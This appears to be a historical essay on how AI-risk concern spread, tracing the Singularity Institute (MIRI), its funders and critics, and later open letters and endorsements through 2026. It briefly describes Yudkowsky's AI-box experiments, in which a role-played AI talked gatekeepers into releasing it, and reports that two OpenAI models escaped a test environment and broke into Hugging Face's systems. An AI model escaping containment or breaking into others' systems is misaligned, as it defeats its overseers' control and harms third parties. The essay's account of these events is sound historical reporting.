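Joy left his readers nothing to join, but a smaller group with a narrower interest already had a mailing list, SL4. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, five weeks before a member posted the Washington Post's story about Joy there, according to the wiki chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they unsettle people. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the Singularity Institute's tax forms, quotes his view that an idea four levels beyond the audience "can get you burned at the stake", while an idea one level beyond wins enthusiasm.

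The institute, now called MIRI, makes the case for persistence itself. Its website describes MIRI as the first organization to treat the alignment of superhuman AI, or making such a machine's goals safe for people, as a technical problem, and says it "has played a central role in building the field over the years." MIRI also says its efforts failed to prevent "the current emergency", so the account is partly self-critical. But an organization is a poor judge of its own importance, and some parts of the claim have much better evidence than others.

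### What the mailing lists made of Joy

The story seems to have drawn little attention on SL4. One reply came three weeks later from Greg A (2000), chief executive of Fact Technologies. He recommended a voicemail service that he considered about as competent as a high-school intern, as well as his own firm's technology.

The argument was livelier on the Extropians list, an older forum for technological optimists where Yudkowsky also wrote. Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, called Joy's essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and thought it a little sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Two days later, Fehlinger (2000) posted *Bill Joy: enemy of the Singularity?*, using the list's word for the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to drive progress. Fehlinger used Joy's text editor every day and hadn't yet read the essay, but the comparison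 with Einstein's letter irritated him. He asked when Joy had acquired the public standing for such a gesture.

Others resented Joy as an outsider who hadn't done the reading. Max More's reply for the Extropy Institute opens by accusing him of publicly showing his ignorance of earlier work on future technologies. *Responses to Joy in Wired* predicts that every pressure group will start phrasing its demands in the language of relinquishment, and jokes about what Greenpeace will want people to relinquish next.

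Brian Atkins, who would soon co-found the institute, wanted the opposite of what Joy did. In *Re: Article critiquing Bill Joy*, Atkins (2000) wrote on 10 June that any rational person should want to push this kind of research ahead, and that people who didn't were "likely to find themselves dead." A few days later he suggested that Wired would soon have to consider whether accelerating the singularity was an alternative to relinquishment or waiting to see.

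The programmer Hal Finney quoted that suggestion and made the most useful criticism of Joy on either list. In *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*, Finney (2000) thought it unfortunate that Joy had lumped three technologies together, because each was dangerous for a different reason. He feared misuse of nanotechnology and accidents with biotechnology. With AI, he thought the likelier problem was a subtle one, that people would live in a world where humans might not be the most intelligent beings. Anyone who accepted Finney's point had a reason to work on AI separately.

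In February 2001, seven months after he had helped to found the institute, Yudkowsky gave his own view of Joy in *Re: Bill Joy again* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He defended Joy's remark about the perfection of extreme evil against a list member who thought it unhinged. He considered all the threats Joy named "more or less real" but the remedies unworkable, and he thought Joy was in a permanent state of future shock. If aliens landed, he wrote, Joy would run around in circles while the Men in Black asked the aliens for their passports. Yudkowsky said he tried to cultivate the Men in Black's attitude.

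The people who later became the best-known example of sustained work on the dangers of AI did not see themselves as following Joy. They shared some of his fears but rejected his proposal, and one of them, Atkins, wanted the research to go faster.

### A project to build superhuman AI

The institute began as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI. In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced a long paper on how to do it, in a notice that appeared as Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* (2000). The paper discussed a "seed" AI, a program that could understand and rewrite its own source code. On 27 July Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The Atkinses provided the early money. MIRI's own history gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human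 AI."

The institute's tax forms make the early aim sound more cautious. The stated purpose on the forms for 2000 to 2006, as Timelines quotes it, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both accounts describe an organization that meant to build AI, and they are easy to reconcile, since a form for 2000 would normally be filled in the following year, when Yudkowsky was already writing about friendliness.

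The institute took years to turn to the dangers of AI, and the date depends on what counts as turning. By his own later account, Yudkowsky realized at some point between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The publications are firmer evidence. He released *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to give a superintelligence safe goals, in draft in April 2001 and in full that June. A month later the institute launched a programming language called Flare to help build the AI. In 2004 he proposed that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. By 2005 the institute was giving talks on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and he was writing two chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes.

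The institute kept its plan to build the machine through all this. In its tax forms from 2007, it wrote of developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and in 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. In February 2011 its staff said they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. The stated mission became ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact only in 2013, and even then the institute reserved the right to build such an intelligence "as necessary".

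The institute took the danger seriously from 2001, presented itself as working on catastrophic risk from about 2005, and in 2013 stopped treating building superhuman AI as its main business. This weakens the simplest version of the persistence story, in which a few people saw the danger in 2000 and kept working until the world agreed with them. In the early years they persisted with a subject, superhuman AI, and their opinion of it changed as they worked. But that change may also be an argument for persistence, because people who had made one public statement and then left the subject would have had no occasion to change their minds.

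### The thin years, 2001 to 2005

The institute received tax-exempt status and began accepting donations in April 2001. From 2002 to 2004 it filed the short tax form for small charities. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005, and it reported on the forms that, because he was also an officer, none of this money came from public donations.

Yudkowsky produced most of the institute's early output. In 2002 he began staging what he called AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI locked inside a computer and a volunteer gatekeeper tried not to let it out. He won the first two that year and a third in 2005. The results are suggestive, but they come from one man playing against three volunteers. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that the project needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped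 to write a book on rationality to attract them.

The director, Tyler Emerson, arrived in March 2004, and an advocacy director followed in April. At the end of that year the institute had about $32,400 in the bank, according to figures in *SIAI—An Examination*. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Nearly five years after its founding, it had few staff, had cancelled a programming language, and had published some long documents on the web.

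### Summits, essays and a theft, 2006 to 2009

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped the institute operate on a larger scale. Over the winter of 2005 to 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the board of advisors. That May the institute worked with Thiel and Kurzweil to hold its first Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became an annual conference. The 2007 Summit cost about $101,600 to run and was free to attend. The institute began charging fees and taking sponsors in 2008, and by 2010 the event made a surplus.

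In 2007 three men gave a total of $323,000: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The man who compiled the tax figures had expected to find many small donors, and wrote that he must have been badly mistaken.

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published a long series of essays on how to reason well, known as the Sequences. They were probably the rationality book he had promised SL4 in 2003. In late 2008 he and Hanson argued there about whether a self-improving AI could quickly get far ahead of everyone else. In February 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a discussion website, and he finished the Sequences that April. The institute also began a programme for visiting fellows, and its researchers presented papers at conferences on computing and philosophy.

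Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar became president. In November the institute discovered a theft. It reported a loss of $118,803, nearly a fifth of the year's gross receipts of $631,794. A contributor to the comments on *siai fundraising*, an earlier draft of the tax analysis, thought that only one contractor had the necessary access to the accounts and that the financial controls had plainly been inadequate. Amy Willey, the intern who uncovered the theft, was chief operating officer by the following spring. The institute was fragile enough that it could have closed in 2009, and people who argue for persistence tend to overlook how much luck its survival involved.

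### The books from 2010 to 2014

Figures for the next five years come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which extracts them from the tax forms. The last column is the combined pay of officers and other staff.

| Year | Income | Spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $201,200 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $320,630 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $428,321 |
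| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $301,389 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $438,337 |

The institute spent about $4.6 million over the five years, less than a fortieth of the biodefence fund that Joy's venture capital firm announced in 2006. Salaries were modest for the Bay Area. In early 2011 the institute paid its four full-time employees between about $36,000 and $80,000 a year. It also gave several researchers room and board, and paid some of them $1,500 a month as well.

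The institute gave up a lot to concentrate on research. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organization, announced that it had bought the Summit. In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in April its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Its spending fell by almost half that year. It also held five workshops on logic, probability and reflection, where mathematicians worked on problems such as how a program could reason reliably about its own behaviour.

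### How persistence is supposed to work

The best-known academic version of the general argument is in the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time, money and reputation in promoting a proposal. He found that the successful ones had some claim to a hearing, and political connections or skill at negotiating, but he thought their most important asset was probably tenacity. They spent years giving talks, writing papers and buttonholing officials, so they had a worked-out proposal ready when a crisis or a change of government briefly created an opportunity. Kingdon did not think tenacity created the opportunity. A claim to a hearing is also close to prominence, so he was describing people who mostly had some standing already. The institute had very little, which makes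 it a harder test of his idea than the Washington insiders he interviewed.

For the institute, the process would begin with a stable address. Someone who became worried about AI in 2001, 2006 or 2011 could find the same people and write to them. Wired tried something similar in 2000, when it gave Joy's readers an email address where they could ask for updates on the essay and its technologies. Finney asked to subscribe and had heard nothing back when he wrote about it. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000. Most must have given after 2014 or in small amounts, but the institute was there to receive their donations whenever they gave.

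The arguments also accumulated. While Joy held back his book, Yudkowsky published his first attempts, declared parts of them obsolete and wrote more. He published *The Plan to Singularity* on New Year's Day 2000 and that September called it largely out of date. By 2009 the institute's supporters could point a sceptic to a debate with an economist, several conference papers and hundreds of essays. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009. It was the first edition to mention friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky. This is some of the best evidence for the persistence view, because it is in print, comes from two experts who didn't work for the institute, and predates the famous endorsements by several years. But a citation is a small thing, and doesn't show that the students who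 used the book became worried.

Recruitment took years, and it is hard to imagine without a permanent organization to join. Carl Shulman was the gatekeeper who let the AI out in 2005. In 2009 he presented papers on arms control and machine ethics, and by 2011 he was working to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. Muehlhauser began as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Nate Soares was working at Google when he came to a workshop in December 2013. The institute announced in March 2014 that it had hired him, and he became director in 2015.

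The institute reported in 2009 that many of its visiting fellows had first found it through LessWrong. Several larger donors first made contact through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. Nobody planning a campaign on the dangers of AI would have included fan fiction. This history supports a modest form of the argument for persistence, that a group that lasts long enough can try many odd things and needs only a few to work.

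The same freedom to experiment weakens the claim that the institute persisted with one issue. In early 2011 Vassar was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on topics such as diet and nutrition, partly to show that the institute's people were good at reasoning. When an interviewer asked why they had so few achievements, the staff answered that they had done "a lot of changing paths", and gave Flare as an example. Yudkowsky is the only person who worked on the problem throughout these years, so the case for persistence depends largely on him.

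### The people it reached

Thiel's support is the best documented of the institute's important connections because donor lists and tax forms record it. It began with the matched donations of 2005 to 2006 and continued until 2015. In early 2011 the staff estimated that $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the previous year had come from him. According to *siai fundraising*, the institute couldn't have provided the services it did without his early support.

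Thiel's funding is awkward for a theory that credits persistent, obscure people. The institute was five years old when his money arrived, and most of its visible growth came afterwards. Persistence can explain why there was something for him to support in 2005, but a rich and well-known man then kept it going. A defender of the theory can answer that patrons need someone to fund, and that Thiel followed through by paying salaries rather than lending his name to a public warning.

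Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, was the institute's next important convert. Records show that from December 2010 to January 2011 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000, but how he came to be convinced is less certain. The staff told Karnofsky (2011), who was interviewing them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. The interview notes date from about the time of the donation, so they don't depend on distant memory, but the staff were using the story to impress a visitor. Even if the story is true, the arguments weren't necessarily right, since his failure to find a rebuttal in a few days may only mean that few people had thought about them enough to have an answer ready. But Tallinn needed a body of argument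 to test, and by 2010 the institute had spent a decade writing one. He later co-founded two other organizations concerned with threats to humanity, and he has named the institute as a key source of his views on AI.

The evidence linking the institute to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, comes mainly from participants' memories. According to the journalist Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*, two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, came to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010 hoping to meet Thiel. They got into a party at his house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of asking for money. They made their pitch afterwards, and Thiel became one of their first investors. The Summit and Thiel's investment are certain, but only the participants can say why the two men came and what won Thiel over. Sam Altman, the head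 of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took general AI seriously. Altman was looking back thirteen years at another company's first investment, so his remark is better evidence of Yudkowsky's reputation than of what happened in 2010.

If the story is accurate, the institute's conference helped finance a company trying to build what the institute had come to fear. Atkins would have welcomed that kind of influence in June 2000, but the institute should have found it worrying in 2010. It also makes persistence harder to separate from progress in the machines, because the institute's persistence may have contributed to that progress.

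Ideas went in both directions between the institute and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had published on superintelligence in 1998, before the institute existed, so he can't count as its recruit. He and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book for which Yudkowsky had written two chapters in 2005, and Bostrom became a research advisor to the institute. According to Timelines, the institute also "contributed substantially" to the publication of his *Superintelligence* in 2014. The chapters and the advisory post are easy to check, but it is harder to know how much of *Superintelligence* Bostrom would have written without Yudkowsky. The two had been exchanging ideas for years, and perhaps neither could say exactly.

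The physicist Max Tegmark is a similar case. The Summits reportedly played "a key causal role" both in getting him interested in the subject and in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which he and Tallinn helped to start in 2014. The dates fit, but the causal claim is someone's recollection.

### "More or less ignoring you"

The institute had reached Thiel and Tallinn, but it had almost no standing with AI specialists. Karnofsky was about as sympathetic an outsider as it could have hoped for. He agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and a friendly one, if it came first, would be enormously valuable, but he did not believe the institute's work would help. Many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for instance as speakers at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out. He had seen few decisive rebuttals of its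 arguments, and he suspected this was because the people best placed to answer were "more or less ignoring you."

Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that outsiders could judge, such as patents, publications outside philosophy or a product that sold. He suggested that if the staff had rare insight into general AI, they should be able to produce something harmless and valuable along the way, like better speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing knowledge that was generally useful for building AI could be dangerous and might work directly against their mission.

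The staff faced a real difficulty, because showing expertise in building AI would have earned them a hearing, but they thought it might also hasten what they feared. That was also a very convenient reason for having nothing to show, and Karnofsky was right not to take it on trust. Some supporters argued that the project was worth funding at even an infinitesimal chance of success, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected that argument, which resembles the Pascal's wager that Max More had accused Joy of making, and the staff said they didn't use it either.

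He was harsher in public. On 11 May 2012 he published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He argued that even an AI with carefully designed "friendly" goals would be extremely dangerous, since nobody could be sure the design was right. He thought the institute had neglected a safer possibility, a "tool" AI that works out answers and leaves people to act on them, as mapping software suggests a route without driving the car. He also thought the institute's record and endorsements were too weak to justify confidence in its staff.

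The institute answered in two parts. Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism of the organization and described how he was fixing its management. Yudkowsky contested the point about tools, arguing that a machine which only recommended plans would still have to choose among plans too complicated for people to check, so its designers would face many of the same problems. The concession probably mattered more. Muehlhauser later received credit for making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors, and its turn to mathematical research the next year gave outsiders more work they could judge.

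The criticism suggests a narrower version of the persistence view. After twelve years, the institute had not persuaded leading AI researchers, and by its staff's own account it had only recently begun trying seriously to publish in academic journals. It had persuaded a few rich people from the technology business and a fair number of clever young people. If persistence made the issue last, it did so by keeping the arguments and the people available until someone with more standing took an interest.

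Karnofsky kept meeting with the institute. In October 2013 he and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei discussed its strategy with it, and in January 2014 he met with it again to discuss existential risk. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had also been on the first call between Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed", according to its write-up. By then Bostrom's book and the open letter of 2015 had made the subject far more respectable, so the grant can't show that persistence alone won the critics over.

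## The case for prominence: endorsements from 2014 to 2026

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers convened by the AAAI, the field's main American society, reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. In the spring of 2014 most AI researchers still ignored MIRI, which was nearly fourteen years old. Within the next nine months, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk warned publicly about advanced AI, and Musk put $10 million into research on making it safe.

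The change came quickly, when different people began making the arguments. If persistence had been enough, it should have come gradually as the arguments accumulated. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been publishing much the same arguments for over a decade, so the main difference in 2014 was the standing of the people making them.

### What sociologists would expect

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed an account of how such changes happen in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005). They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organized, collective attempt to advance a programme of ideas that others in the field find contentious. They consider all such movements political, because changing what a field studies also changes who gets its money and attention.

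Their theory has four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as research funding, jobs and prestige, if it has places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, and if its members frame their ideas to fit concerns that people in the field already have.

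In July 2014, MIRI's director interviewed Frickel about the theory. The published interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), presented the propositions as a promising starting point based on case studies, without claiming that anyone had tested them comprehensively.

They fit the record fairly well. MIRI had places to meet recruits, but mostly its own websites and conferences, away from the departments where AI researchers trained. It had little money and nobody of high standing in the field. Russell had that standing as co-author of the standard textbook. He also complained, on the website Edge in November 2014, that AI research had concentrated on machines that are good at achieving an objective and had neglected whether the objective was what people really wanted.

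Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, an entrepreneur, were outsiders to the field, so the proposition about high-status complaints applies to them only loosely. In this theory, Musk matters mostly as a source of money. Joy was also an outsider to the roboticists and nanotechnologists he criticized, and he brought them no funding. "Relinquishment" was also close to the worst way to frame his proposal to people whose careers depended on the research.

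But the theory supports the prominence view only in part, because recruiting and framing are organizers' work. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the winning ideas are those "whose champions strategically organize support". The theory is also hard to refute, since each proposition is only about what makes a result more likely and none is weighted. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post about the theory, makes the related criticism that Frickel and Gross insist on specifying precise mechanisms but discuss very few.

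### The statements of 2014

At least two of the warnings of 2014 came before Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July, so the dates only partly support the common claim that the book set off that year's warnings. On 1 May, Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article in the Independent, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In June, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in AI to keep an eye on a technology he thought might be dangerous.

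The book's influence on Musk was clearest in August, when he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Hawking gave his most famous warning in December, when he told the BBC in an interview about his new communication software that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race."

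So the book can't have started the public warnings. It did give Musk and the journalists who wrote about him a long argument by an Oxford philosopher to cite, which was much easier to take seriously than a series of blog posts.

None of these statements needed an organization to publicize it. Four eminent professors could get an article about a film into a newspaper, and Musk could post his from a phone. But Bostrom wrote his book while directing the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Tegmark was setting up the Future of Life Institute when the Independent article came out. That article named four small institutes, including MIRI, as almost the only places doing serious research on the problem. The warnings could have been made without those institutes, but anyone who wanted to act on them would have had nowhere to go. Until the end of 2014, the main visible result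 was publicity, which Joy's warning had also received.

### Puerto Rico and $10 million

Specialists and money both arrived in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute invited about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizers admitted no journalists and shared nobody's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. Joy, by contrast, had gone to the press first, hoping that the experts would follow.

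By the end, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The letter came with a detailed document on research priorities, so researchers who agreed with the letter could choose a problem and start work. Thousands of people signed later, including Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

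Musk announced his $10 million gift at the conference. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) gives his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and so was giving the money. This is some of the best evidence for the prominence view, because a donor cited the signatories' standing as his reason for giving a specific sum. The gift was more than twice what MIRI had spent in the previous five years.

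The institute received nearly 300 grant applications. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy provided some of the money. The recipients included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. She was describing her own employer's success, so the applications are better evidence of growing interest than her account, although academics apply for most kinds of funding.

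The letter and the gift received no more coverage than Joy's warning. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists fifteen outlets that covered the letter and six that covered the gift. Some of the reports were amused in tone, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The researchers' signatures and the grants made the difference, since Joy had neither.

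The Future of Life Institute chose the guests, circulated the letter and ran the grants competition. A defender of persistence could point to this organizing work, but the institute was a volunteer group less than a year old, so its role hardly shows that long persistence was necessary. Its circle did overlap with the older one around MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had donated to MIRI, and a group photograph in Conn's review includes Michael Vassar and Nate Soares, who had each run MIRI at some point.

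Without a group like this, Musk would have had no letter to cite and nobody ready to distribute his money to universities. He would probably have spent money on AI anyway. That December he and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges, to build advanced AI and make it benefit everyone. Prominent people's worry about AI therefore helped to finance another company that built it, as the Summit may have done for DeepMind.

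Fame and good organization didn't always produce results. In July 2015 the same institute published a letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Demis Hassabis and six past presidents of the AAAI, as did over 17,000 other people. Ten years later governments were still discussing the rules. A ban was harder to get than the money that followed the January letter, because it needed the agreement of the countries that wanted the weapons rather than that of one rich man.

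### Hinton's resignation and a single sentence

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, the method behind modern AI. He closely fits Frickel and Gross's description of a high-status intellectual with a complaint, since he was criticizing the direction of a field he had helped to create.

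Hinton is also the best example of prominence working without an organization. He had no campaign, and like Joy he admitted that he had no solution. He could have resigned and given his interviews even if no AI safety group had existed. His own effect is harder to determine, because the recent systems whose progress he said had changed his mind were also alarming other people that spring.

Two organizations were collecting signatures at about that time. In March the Future of Life Institute had asked in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk, Wozniak and Russell signed it, but no pause followed, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records.

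The other was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit about a year old. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

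The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable, and the one-sentence statement as an attempt to establish a consensus. One commenter on the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, preferred the shorter statement in some ways, because well-known names are quick to verify and a broad coalition can more easily agree on one simple claim. Its weakness is that a company head could sign it without changing anything at work.

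Governments responded quickly to the statement, and far more strongly than any had to Joy's warning. Eight days after it appeared, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

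The statement was not responsible for all of this. Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before Hinton's resignation became public, and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement appeared. There is better evidence that the statement gave politicians something to quote than that it changed their plans.

Hinton and Bengio would have spoken even without the Center for AI Safety. But Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran rival companies, and none of them could easily have asked the other two to sign his own text. The Center, a non-profit with nothing to sell, could ask all three. It was only about a year old, though it had money from Open Philanthropy, whose founders had been arguing with the older institute since before 2012. So it needed independence and some funding more than a long history.

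### The employees' letter of July 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and five Nobel laureates signed it. The AI companies continued their work, and nine months later some of their staff asked for a way to slow down.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

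The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who led AI safety at Google DeepMind. Unlike Joy and Hawking, they had standing in the field they were worried about. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog group, who found it striking that people from such bitter rivals agreed.

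The signatories were still a small minority of their colleagues. A copy of the launch-day list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because it divides signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. By 19 September the site of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,386 people, most of whom had signed on the first day.

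Signing was also riskier at some companies than at others. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reported that Anthropic's management had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous work. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Meta declined to comment on the letter, so the 62 signatures from its employees may be stronger evidence of private concern.

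The letter's wording helped it attract signatories, including people who doubted that anyone should ever use the tools for pacing. thezvi thought the crucial choices were to ask for preparation without demanding an immediate slowdown, to write of "pacing" instead of a pause, and to leave out the full extent of the danger. Frickel and Gross would call this framing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Because the signatories' opinions differed so much, the letter is weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

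Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the petition, The Decoder reported. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* describes their part only as "support", and employees had been passing the petition around before it became public. The staff could probably have produced some statement by themselves, since their leaders were already talking this way, but gathering hundreds of anonymous signatures from competing companies is harder without an outsider whom everyone trusts to check them.

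The long years of work on AI safety contributed less directly, by supplying some of the signatories. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who appear in the 2015 photograph with Vassar and Soares, signed as Google employees. Evan Hubinger, who had earlier worked at MIRI, signed as a research lead at Anthropic. People who had been outsiders to the industry now had jobs and some influence in it, so by 2026 it was becoming hard to tell persistence and prominence apart.

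The companies reacted first, with OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsing the idea of developing such tools. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, also reported that Altman had said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But Altman had his own reason to talk about pacing, because OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

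White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other developers backed Amodei's call in September to slow the pace of frontier AI, but that policymakers' reactions were mixed. By mid-October the White House and several leading companies had released a joint commitment on the responsibilities of frontier developers. Londono (2026) described it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary step towards self-regulation. The employees had asked for something different, government support of an international effort, and no direct connection between their document and the joint commitment has been established.

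Open letters were also becoming common. On 10 November the head of the Global Network Initiative, a technology and human rights group, published a comparison of four recent letters on AI governance (Pielemeier, 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). A famous signature probably attracts less notice when there are so many letters.

### Bill Gates repeats the experiment

On 26 August 2026, four weeks after the employees' letter, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay on his website about the dangers of AI. Gates is more famous than Joy ever was and had long been known as an optimist about technology. His essay was nearly 6,000 words long, about half the length of Joy's.

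The publicity worked much as it had in 2000. *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026) carried an interview with Gates on the morning the essay was published. He said there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. Fortune had seen the essay in advance, as Garreau and Markoff must have seen Joy's. ABC and CBS covered it the same day, and Gates discussed it on CNN.

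Gates described three dangers. Many jobs would disappear for good, AI would help people do more harm, and chatbots could stunt children's development and replace human relationships. He included under the second danger the possibility that AI systems might act against human interests and escape control. Joy had opened with the replacement of humanity by machines. Some coverage narrowed the subject further, to jobs, as in CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026).

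Unlike Joy, Gates put a list of remedies in the essay itself. Comic Sands' *Bill Gates Warns Rise Of AI* (2026) quotes the three headings: a new system for managing the transition, some jobs set aside for humans, and a new balance between taxes on labour and on capital. International Business Times Australia's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'* reports that he called these jobs "human reserved", wanted countries, including China, to coordinate on them, and admitted that it would be hard to settle who decides which jobs qualify. One of his examples was caregiving, and he recalled the people who had looked after his father during the later stages of Alzheimer's disease.

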